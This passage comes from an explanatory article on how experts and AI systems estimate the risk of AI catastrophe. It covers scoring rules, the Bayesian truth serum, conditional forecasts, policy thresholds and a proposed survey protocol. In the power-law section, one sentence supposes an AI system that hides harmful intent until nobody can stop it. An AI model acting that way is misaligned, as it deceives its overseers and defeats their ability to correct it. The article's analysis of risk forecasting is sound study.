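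This experiment was easier than a question about extinction would be, because the superforecasters who took part were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, and actual outcomes would soon expose any inaccurate forecasts. On extinction, each team would be predicting the forecasts of people who were trying to predict theirs.

### Does it pay people to conform?

An expert who earns money by matching a group seems to have a direct reason to conform. Karger and colleagues answer this with a model in which a forecaster cares about the truth and about the prize. If a is the weight she puts on the truth and b the weight she puts on the prize, her best answer is

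stated probability = (a × her own estimate + b × the answer she expects from the others) / (a + b)

Each forecaster in the model has one piece of evidence, which is as likely to be too high as too low. She has no reason to think the others' evidence leans in either direction, so she expects their average estimate to equal her own. The two terms are then equal, so she tells the truth however large the prize is.

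The payment stops rewarding truthful answers when Lena expects the other team to be wrong. Her own estimate is 20%, after giving weight to colleagues who average 10%. If the other team resembles those colleagues, and she cares three times as much about the prize for matching that team as about the truth, she reports (20 + 3 × 10) / 4 = 12.5% and so defers to her colleagues' view a second time.

Forecasters with private information may also be tempted to leave it out of their answers. A laboratory employee who has seen an alarming unpublished result would lose money by using it if the other team hadn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. That assumption may hold for an obscure article but not for a company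 secret, which all 50 outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

A shared social bias can persist even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose 40 experts each privately believe 20% but think the others believe 5%, because nobody likes to sound alarmist in public. If they care mainly about the prize, they all say about 5%, and each earns nearly the full amount for a number that none of them believes. If the experts instead believe 5% because of a shared error, both teams report it and their agreement looks like confirmation.

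Something like this second case happened in Karger and colleagues' other study. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams couldn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Their combined median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths without new policies, but almost 379,000 people died. They forecast about 110,000 deaths for 2021, and nearly three times that many people had died that year by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring could not penalise an error that both teams made.

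In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. They put the average difference at 15%, which is small compared with the disagreements about AI. But these forecasters were chosen for their track records and worked on a subject with plenty of data.

A simple precaution is to ask for both the expert's own probability and her prediction of the other group's median, and to pay only for the prediction. Lena could then give 20% as her own probability and 10% as her prediction without losing money. She would have no financial reason to distort her own probability, although she would also have none to work hard on it.

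### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec found a way to pay for honest opinions without rewarding agreement with the majority. In his Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

If a person chooses answer k, her score is

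score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ is the share of the group that chose an answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y is her own prediction. The first term, the information score, rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The second, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Prelec allows any positive weight on the second term, and the formula above uses 1.

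Suppose 100 experts say whether they put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 10% or more. These numbers are invented:

| | Experts who say "yes" | Experts who say "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 30 | 70 |
| Share of "yes" they predict | 40% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of all predictions for their answer | 15.2% | 79.7% |
| Information score | ln(30 / 15.2) = 0.68 | ln(70 / 79.7) = −0.13 |
| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.15 |
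| Total | 0.66 | −0.28 |

The minority scores higher because "yes" was about twice as common as the group predicted. But an expert whose true answer was "no" could not have expected to gain by lying. She thought only 10% would say "yes", and on that assumption her information score would be about 0.04 for "no" and −0.14 for "yes".

This scoring method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who considers the risk high therefore expects that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed and differ only because each has added their own opinion as evidence.

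AI experts may not fit that description. A worried researcher in a sceptical university department may think that only 5% of experts share her view, and that the group will predict 15%. She then expects "yes" to score ln(5/15), or −1.1, and "no" to score 0.1, so she expects a higher score from the serum if she hides her worry. Someone who works among safety researchers may have the opposite impression of the field.

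Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others that found the method improved lay people's honesty in online surveys. The *Bayesian Truth Serum* page from Prelec's laboratory at MIT lists applications to chess, medical diagnosis, artistic judgements and political forecasts. Even where the method works, it only helps organisers learn what experts believe, so an expert who sincerely believes 2% because of a mistake will still report 2%.

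### Answers more popular than people expected

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a related rule in 2017 for finding the correct answer. It chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, whose actual share of responses most exceeds the share that respondents predicted on average, rather than the most popular one.

Suppose 65% of a group wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict that 90% of the group will agree. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know the mistake is common, so they predict that 80% will say Philadelphia. The average prediction for "Philadelphia" is 86.5%, which leaves 13.5% for the correct answer. The correct answer actually gets 35%, more than predicted, so it wins despite being in the minority.

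In the invented extinction survey, experts predicted on average that 19% would answer "yes", and 30% did, so "yes" wins there too. But if the worried experts had predicted 70% and the others 20%, the average prediction would have been 35% and "no" would have won, even though every expert's own answer stayed the same. Such predictions are plausible, because in the 2022 tournament the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

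People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can explain why others get it wrong, but those others don't know there is a disagreement to explain. On AI, each side thinks it understands the other's mistake. The rule could also favor the answer of a group with a shared delusion if outsiders underestimated the group's size, so it seems a poor way to settle whether AI will kill everyone. It could still help show where experts misjudge one another's opinions.

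### Better predictors gave lower estimates

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest supplementing ordinary tests of accuracy with tests of how well people predict other forecasters' judgements, a skill called intersubjective accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants in the persuasion tournament who had more of this skill gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI.

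These participants may have been better forecasters. Predicting other people's estimates requires understanding their arguments and noticing when one's own view is unusual, which should also help with other forecasts. If so, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

The other reading is that their views were simply more typical. People often assume that others think as they do, and this assumption works well for anyone near the middle of the group. About half of the participants were superforecasters, and most of them gave low estimates. Someone at 0.5% who assumed everyone agreed with her would therefore have predicted the group's answers better than someone at 20% who did the same, even if she was no better at judging AI.

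The finding doesn't favour either reading. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that a few forecasters with especially strong recent records, including the group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and partly reflected who had come to mind. A better test would compare intersubjective accuracy with accuracy on questions that have since been settled, separately for experts and superforecasters. The first reading would gain support if people who predicted others' opinions well also predicted events better than colleagues with equally typical views.

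### Smaller disasters that someone can count

Organisers can also keep the proper scoring rule and change the event being forecast. In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems forecast disasters over periods from six months to the end of the century. According to Harford, the losses range from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. He argues that we can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones.

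The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each system searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The exercise runs weekly. At launch it used four systems, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and took the median of their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the results from 10 September, alongside answers to a similar question that the institute's panel of human experts gave in May and June:

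| Deadline | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity: AI systems | The same: human experts | Any cause kills at least a tenth: AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

For 2050, the four systems' forecasts of an AI catastrophe ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford quoted a lower 2050 figure, under 5%, which may come from a later weekly run.

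AI systems have earned some trust as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the test should use fresh human results, and proposed a new contest.

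Their record on AI itself is worse. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of that year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had been further off than AI experts over the previous 18 months.

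Asking more AI systems may not help much. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the extinction question from the 2023 researcher survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly echo what people have written. These models would do very well at reciprocal scoring, since each could predict the others' median by giving its own answer.

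### From a thousand deaths to 800 million

A record of smaller disasters could show whether forecasters are generally too alarmed or too relaxed about harm from AI. Suppose they expected five AI disasters of at least a thousand deaths by 2030 and there were 20. That would be a good reason to distrust their low estimates for larger disasters, but it wouldn't justify multiplying those estimates by four, because the error might apply only to the smaller ones.

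The record will also grow more slowly than you would expect from a weekly schedule, because fifty forecasts of the same event amount to little more than one test. AIRO also converts illness and economic damage into equivalent deaths, counting $220 billion as 100,000 lives. Forecasters could therefore build a good record on fraud and cyberattacks without predicting any deaths.

Even a long record would leave a wide gap to cross, because a tenth of humanity is about 800,000 times as many people as a thousand. Suppose the sizes of AI disasters follow a power law, so that the share of disasters above a given size falls by the same factor each time the size grows tenfold:

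share of disasters that reach size x = (x / 1,000)^−c

If 25 disasters of at least a thousand deaths gave an estimate of 0.7 for c, the 95% interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.97. The chance that any one of these disasters reaches 800 million deaths would then be between 1 in 350 and 1 in 530,000. This range assumes that the formula is right. If the largest disasters happen in a different way, for example because an AI system avoids causing visible harm until nobody can stop it, small losses could give no warning. Small disasters might also frighten governments into acting, so having more of them now could reduce the number of large ones later.

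People's opinions about small disasters don't always predict their opinions about large ones either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If superforecasters are still much less worried than experts about extinction, as they were in the 2022 tournament, the smaller event could happen by 2050 without showing which group is right about extinction.

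Organisers could ask for conditional forecasts, in which forecasters say in advance how much a smaller disaster should change their probability of a larger one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. She also gives a 40% chance that AI will kill at least a thousand people by 2029, and says this would raise her 6% to 9%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 4% if this doesn't happen, since 0.4 × 9% + 0.6 × 4% = 6%. In 2029, organisers can score the 40% and hold her to the revision she promised, but nobody can check whether 9% was the right figure.

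AIRO already asks its systems for conditional forecasts about AI progress. When each system assumed that a general index of AI ability would reach the top quarter of its own forecasts within six months, its estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 on the combined measure. But Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It would therefore be sensible to ask people the same questions too.

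## What would make an estimate usable in a decision

Governments have to decide whether to restrict AI, pay for research on its dangers or leave it alone, even though nobody can score a forecast of human extinction. Experts' probabilities may help with these decisions if the experts state what they assume about society's response, and if officials work out beforehand what probability would change their decision. Some critics think governments should decide without these probabilities.

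### The case against using p(doom) in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, had no objection to academics or companies forecasting extinction from AI. Their argument against governments using the forecasts goes roughly like this:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
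2. Forecasters can justify a probability by past cases, by a reliable theory or by their own record of good judgement.
3. No past case is similar enough to extinction from AI.
4. No theory predicts how AI and its regulation will develop.
5. Nobody can measure forecasters' skill at judging very unlikely events.
6. So governments should not restrict AI development because of these probabilities.

The demand for justification comes from the liberal principle that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing models that anyone can download, the companies and their users deserve a better explanation than "experts said 10%". But people who might die because a government did nothing deserve an explanation too, so the principle applies to inaction as well, unless leaving AI alone is the neutral choice.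 In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that precaution is sometimes warranted, but wanted a stronger justification for measures that burden people who aren't responsible for the harm or that bypass normal lawmaking.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the past cases available for estimating AI risk with those used in car insurance. An insurer who switches to a different set of past accidents might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%. People estimating AI risk choose among animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, none of which shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

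Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people have to judge other events with few precedents, such as nuclear escalation. She also described the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when some publications predicted it would not happen. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Their numbers were more useful than the headlines, but history has many invasions to learn from, so the example does little to answer the objection about extinction.

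The lack of a theory is harder to dispute. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. They also use data from nuclear tests to help judge how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on inventions and political choices, and nobody has comparable equations for predicting those.

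To show that track records can't help, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score and about a trillion under a Brier score.

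Those figures are so large because the two forecasters agree on 99% of the questions in the example. If organisers asked only about rare events and counted how many happened, a few hundred forecasts would be enough. So researchers can detect whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks with a suitable test, but someone who passes a test on floods and bank failures might still be wrong about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to a group. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. An official who wants the best estimate has to consider those reasons too, since experts also have reasons to sound calm in public.

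They also suspect that an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of her range, because a logarithmic score penalizes a mistaken 0% so heavily. Suppose she thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, with each power of ten equally likely. Her median is about 0.3% and her mean about 1.4%. Her expected score is best if she reports the mean, as they acknowledge in a footnote. But the mean is also the probability she should act on, so reporting it isn't exaggeration.

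### If nobody knows, what should a government do?

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could know this if forecasts about extinction are so unreliable, and whether policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Hickman similarly asked how much restrictions would increase the risk and what range of risks the policies should suit.

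These are good replies. Someone who refuses to state a probability still has to choose a policy, and the choice usually makes sense only for some probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to the reader's position by asking for policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Accident reporting rules, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government plausibly pass this test.

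However, they also recommended cautiously promoting competition, including through open release of models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This advice is sensible only if such an AI is unlikely or far enough away for governments to change course, so it depends on a judgement about probability, even without a number.

Someone can want policies that work across many possible futures without dismissing the more alarming ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think society's ability to withstand harm is the most neglected defence.

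### Estimates that depend on the response

A single p(doom) also doesn't show how the expert expects people to respond to the danger. Two researchers might both think that building superintelligence without new safeguards would probably kill everyone. One expects governments to stop it in time and says 5%, while the other expects them to fail and says 80%. An official could take the 5% as a reason not to act, even though that estimate depends on governments acting.

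A single probability of AI catastrophe depends partly on how society is expected to respond, so a low one doesn't show that precautions are unnecessary. Similarly, if engineers were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. For this reason, *If Anyone Builds It* prefers several probabilities, each conditional on a different response from society.

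An official considering a measure needs two estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, one with the measure and one without it. Both can assume that companies continue their ordinary commercial safety work. She therefore doesn't need a natural "no response" baseline, which a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rightly said AI lacks because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them.

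Researchers have begun to collect conditional estimates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, given different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

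| Deadline | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel estimated the risk by 2100 under rapid and under slow AI progress, but not the effect of any particular law. If speed itself caused the whole difference between the two estimates, a policy that turned rapid progress into slow progress would cut that risk by four-fifths.

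Participants forecast the effects of policies at a 2023 workshop organised by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. One question was whether AI agents built on language models would start improving the software that runs them. The median forecast was 90% without rules limiting how such agents can call on language models, and 67% with such rules. Only five or six people answered the typical question, so the figures are more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about the policy.

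Answers to "how likely is catastrophe if this law passes?" can mislead even when the forecasters are good. Participants at the workshop thought the US was three times as likely to limit the computing power used in training if a moderate AI disaster came first (30% against 10%). Hearing that the law has passed is therefore bad news about how dangerous AI has turned out to be. An invented example shows how much this can distort the comparison:

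| | Dangerous world | Safer world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 30% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 16% | 4% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 12% | 3% |

The law cuts the risk by a quarter in either world. But a forecaster who thinks the two worlds are equally likely will correctly give a 9.75% risk if the law passes and 9.25% if it doesn't, so the law looks slightly harmful. To avoid this, organisers can ask her to suppose that the law passes for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a tied vote settled by drawing lots.

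### The number that would change the decision

With estimates for both cases, an official can work out how high the risk must be for a measure to be worth its cost. Let p be the probability of a loss of size L, C the cost of the measure, and r the fraction by which it reduces the probability. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C and the expected loss falls to (1 − r)pL. The measure is worth taking when

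C + (1 − r)pL < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (rL)

Suppose the measure costs $50 billion, cuts the risk by a fifth and guards against a loss of $10,000 billion. The threshold is 50 / (0.2 × 10,000), or 2.5%.

| Panel's estimate | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 50 | No |
| 4% | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| 10% | 200 | 50 | Yes |
| 20% | 400 | 50 | Yes |

How much a distortion matters depends on whether it moves the estimate across the official's threshold for acting. If a frightening first speaker moves a panel from 10% to 20%, her decision should stay the same, because both estimates are above the threshold. If he moves it from 1% to 4%, her decision reverses, although the shift is only three percentage points. If the measure cost 300 and was otherwise the same, the threshold would be 15%, and only the shift from 10% to 20% would change her decision.

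The choice of average can change a decision, just as a distortion can. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 31%, the median is 1% and the mean is 4%. An official would reject the measure using the median but accept it using the mean. Neither average is always right, because the tenth expert may know something the others don't or may have misread the question. The official would need to see that expert's reasons.

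Real estimates can also fall on both sides of a threshold. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. With a threshold of 2.5%, an official would have to decide which group to trust. But a measure that costs 1 and cuts the risk by a twentieth has a threshold of 0.2%. That is below both groups' medians, so typical members of each could support the measure without settling their disagreement about AI.

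Some measures can be justified without an estimate. If better defences against cyberattacks pay for themselves even without an AI catastrophe, their net cost is zero or less, and so is the threshold. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite policies are of this kind. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* goes somewhat further, arguing that a 1% chance of developing technology within a decade that humanity might not survive is enough to warrant urgent investigation and precautions. Under the formula, a 1% chance justifies research, which costs little compared with the possible loss, but does not justify every precaution.

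The effect of a measure can be as uncertain as the risk. If the first measure cuts the risk by a twentieth instead of a fifth, its threshold rises from 2.5% to 10%, and if it cuts the risk by two-fifths, the threshold falls to 1.25%. Yet interviewers ask experts how likely a catastrophe is far more often than how much a measure would reduce that risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which examines how much a planner should pay to remove the risk entirely, breaks p(doom) into four component probabilities. It found that nobody had yet collected experts' estimates of them.

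### Where expected loss stops helping

This calculation is harder to do for extinction because people disagree so much about the size of the loss. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, counting only people alive today, points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could reduce the probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is right if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points. If it means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure would be about 800,000.

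Some people also count everyone who might otherwise have been born, which could make the loss millions of times larger. If L in the example rises from 10,000 to 10 million, the threshold falls from 2.5% to 0.0025%. If L is infinite, any measure with any chance of helping is worth any price. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

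Restrictions can also increase the risk, so a very large loss doesn't automatically favour them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave society relying on a protection that a single leak could defeat. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the measure in the example cuts the risk by a fifth and a 40% chance that it raises it by a fifth. The expected reduction in risk is then only 4%, and the threshold rises to 12.5%. As L grows, the measure's monetary cost stops mattering, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether the measure reduces or increases the risk.

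The formula also assumes that a government must act now or never. Waiting a year may bring better evidence, but no one can reverse an extinction that happens in the meantime. A mistaken restriction is easier to reverse in principle, though governments don't always give up powers once they have them. The formula also leaves out who bears the cost. A government may treat people's rights as a limit on its actions, even when the expected benefit of violating them is large, rather than as another cost to add to C.

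Officials should use the threshold, meaning the probability of AI catastrophe at which their decision would change, to check whether disagreement about the probability affects that decision, rather than to calculate the decision itself. If every plausible estimate is on the same side of the threshold, they can stop arguing about the number.

### A protocol for estimating the risk

*The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom). The following protocol is this reference's own synthesis of the methods and experiments described so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

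1. Fix the event, the deadline and the policy conditions. Organisers could ask for the probability that AI will have reduced humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by the end of 2050, once under existing rules and once with the proposed measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) would also have them state where and how AI is in use, and what evidence and assumptions the estimate rests on. It points out that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through gradual institutional change, without a sudden catastrophe, so a question about mass death leaves out part of the existential risk. Fixed wording keeps differences in meaning from looking like disagreement about AI.

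2. Recruit from a stated population. This might be a random sample of authors from named conferences, plus the safety researchers at a published list of organisations. Organisers should report how many people they invited, how many declined and how many dropped out. This doesn't remove selection, but it lets readers judge how serious it could be.

3. Collect private estimates and reasons before showing any number. The background material should leave out published estimates as well. Most experts will have seen some anyway, so organisers should ask which ones they remember and whether they have given one in public. This limits anchoring and herding, and records some of the influence that it can't prevent.

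4. Randomise the format. Half the experts answer in percentages and half in odds, and half of each group sees examples of rare events. The format changed lay people's median by a factor of 600,000, and its effect on AI experts is unknown. If the formats put the panel on opposite sides of the threshold, the panel hasn't settled the question.

5. Record independent impressions and all-things-considered views separately, in that order. Anyone who combines the panel's estimates can then avoid counting the same opinions twice.

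6. Exchange reasons before numbers. Experts read one another's arguments without names or probabilities, in a different random order for each reader. This gives a good argument from the minority a chance to persuade people before they learn that it comes from the minority.

7. Ask for new estimates in private. The form should be blank, not pre-filled with old answers, and experts should be free to keep their first number. After they have given a new independent impression, organisers show them the panel's numbers and ask for a final all-things-considered view. If Lena goes from 30% to 26% after reading the reasons and then gives 18% as her final view, readers can see how much she moved at each stage.

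8. Publish both rounds and the full spread, with the exact questions. Bouchard found that the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel what share of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030, then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. These are different quantities, and readers could notice this only because the institute had published the question.

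Organisers could also ask each expert which events in the next two years would change their estimate, and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* used interviews with 24 people, most of them experts on AI or existential risk, to find questions about such events. There is initial evidence that the interviews produced more informative questions than the usual methods do.

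The size of such changes can be more informative than the final number. A researcher who goes from 99% to 90% still sounds alarmed, but her odds of catastrophe have fallen from 99:1 to 9:1. She has found evidence strong enough to divide the odds by 11, which her colleagues would probably want to know about.

### Costs and objections

Anonymity protects experts from their employers and critics, but it also lets them be careless without consequences. Hickman wants forecasters to stake their reputations so that people can see who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress. Organisers could give each expert a permanent code name, score their short-range forecasts under it and publish the record. Readers could then check whether an expert who gave a 30% chance of catastrophe had forecast last year's AI progress well, without knowing who it was. In a small field, some people would guess who the experts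 were, and officials still couldn't call an anonymous expert to a hearing.

Suitable experts are also scarce and have limited time. A single event with two deadlines, two policy conditions and two kinds of view already requires eight probabilities per round. In the cyberattack study, the SaferAI team reduced the work by skipping every factor with a baseline probability of at least 85%. Organisers of an extinction panel could likewise drop questions whose answers couldn't move the result across the threshold.

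Small panels also can't detect modest differences between estimates given as percentages and estimates given as odds. Suppose the experts' estimates have a standard deviation of one power of ten, which seems realistic given how far they disagree. With 60 experts split equally between the two formats, organisers would reliably notice a fivefold difference but would often miss a twofold one. They would need about 350 experts to detect a twofold difference reliably.

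Language models could help with some of the preparation for surveying experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses them to play both the experts and the mediator who summarises the answers, so researchers can repeat the whole procedure after changing a single input. These trial runs could help find confusing questions before researchers take up experts' time, although a wording that confuses people may not confuse a model. They would not supply additional independent opinions.

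Narayanan and Kapoor worry that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret just as vaguely. They mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Verbal estimates are also open to interpretation. Hickman cites a test in which 23 NATO officers gave widely differing probabilities for phrases such as "almost certainly". A report could avoid some false precision by saying that 38 of 60 experts were above the decision threshold and 22 below it, instead of giving the risk as 6.3%.

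The most serious objection is that if experts have no good basis for a number, a better procedure will only record their guesses more carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor would still reject restrictions based on those guesses, though they say forecasts should come with a clear account of the process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for providing one. The protocol would help officials find out whether the guesses agree closely enough for the decision at hand, and sometimes they wouldn't.

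### A short version for interviews and panels

An interviewer has five minutes, not two rounds, but could still avoid the worst problems:

- Name the event and the deadline, and say what the guest should assume about new laws.
- Ask for the reasons first, and don't mention anyone else's number.
- Ask for the guest's own conclusion, then ask whether other people's opinions change it.
- Let the guest give a range or decline to give a number.
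- Report the answer with its conditions, and keep words such as "more than".

A suitable question might be, "If governments add no new rules, how likely is it that AI will have killed nearly everyone by 2050?" The interviewer could then ask how an international limit on the most powerful systems would change the answer.

With very little effort, a panel chair can also have the panellists write down their answers to the same question before anyone speaks, then show all the answers at once so that the first speaker can't anchor the others. This doesn't reduce fear of the audience, because the answers still have names attached. To limit that too, the chair could collect the answers beforehand and show them without names, though with four panellists the audience may guess who wrote what.

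### An experiment with AI experts

Whether these precautions are necessary depends on how strongly the setting affects AI experts' estimates, which researchers could measure directly. They might recruit 240 experts, slightly fewer than in the Delphi study of AI risks, and have them agree beforehand to answer under any of the conditions. Each would privately estimate the same precisely defined risk a week before the event.

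The researchers would then form 60 panels of four at random. Panellists would take turns, in random order, typing an estimate and a one-sentence explanation on a shared screen. In half the panels they would use their own names, and in the other half code names. Typing makes anonymity possible without changing anything else about the session. A third of the panels in each half would answer in front of AI safety researchers, a third in front of government officials and a third in front of journalists who were free to publish. The next day, each panellist would give another private estimate.

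| What varies at random | What researchers would compare | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Name or code name | Change from the first private estimate to the stated one | Effect of being identifiable |
| Speaking order | Later speakers' movement towards the opening number | Anchoring, learning and conformity combined |
| Audience | Average change before each audience | Adjustment to what listeners may think |

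The next day's private estimates would help explain why panelists moved towards the opening speaker's estimate. Movement that disappeared overnight would probably be conformity, while movement that lasted could be learning or anchoring. To separate those two, the researchers could show additional panels the opening speaker's explanation without the number.

The experiment could detect fairly small effects because it compares each expert with herself. Suppose people's changes typically differ by a factor of two, and changes within a panel have a correlation of 0.2. The study would then reliably detect an effect of naming that shifted estimates from 10% to 14%, or a difference between two audiences of 10% versus 15%. Adding ten questions about AI that will have answers within a year would also help, because researchers could check whether the changes people make in front of an audience bring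 them closer to the truth or further from it.

If a study found that attaching names to estimates barely changed them, organisers could drop anonymity and gain accountability. If only speaking order affected the estimates, chairs could solve most of the problem by revealing all the answers at once. A finding of small effects would be less reassuring than it seems, though, because the experts who most fear publicity would probably refuse to take part if their names and estimates might reach journalists.
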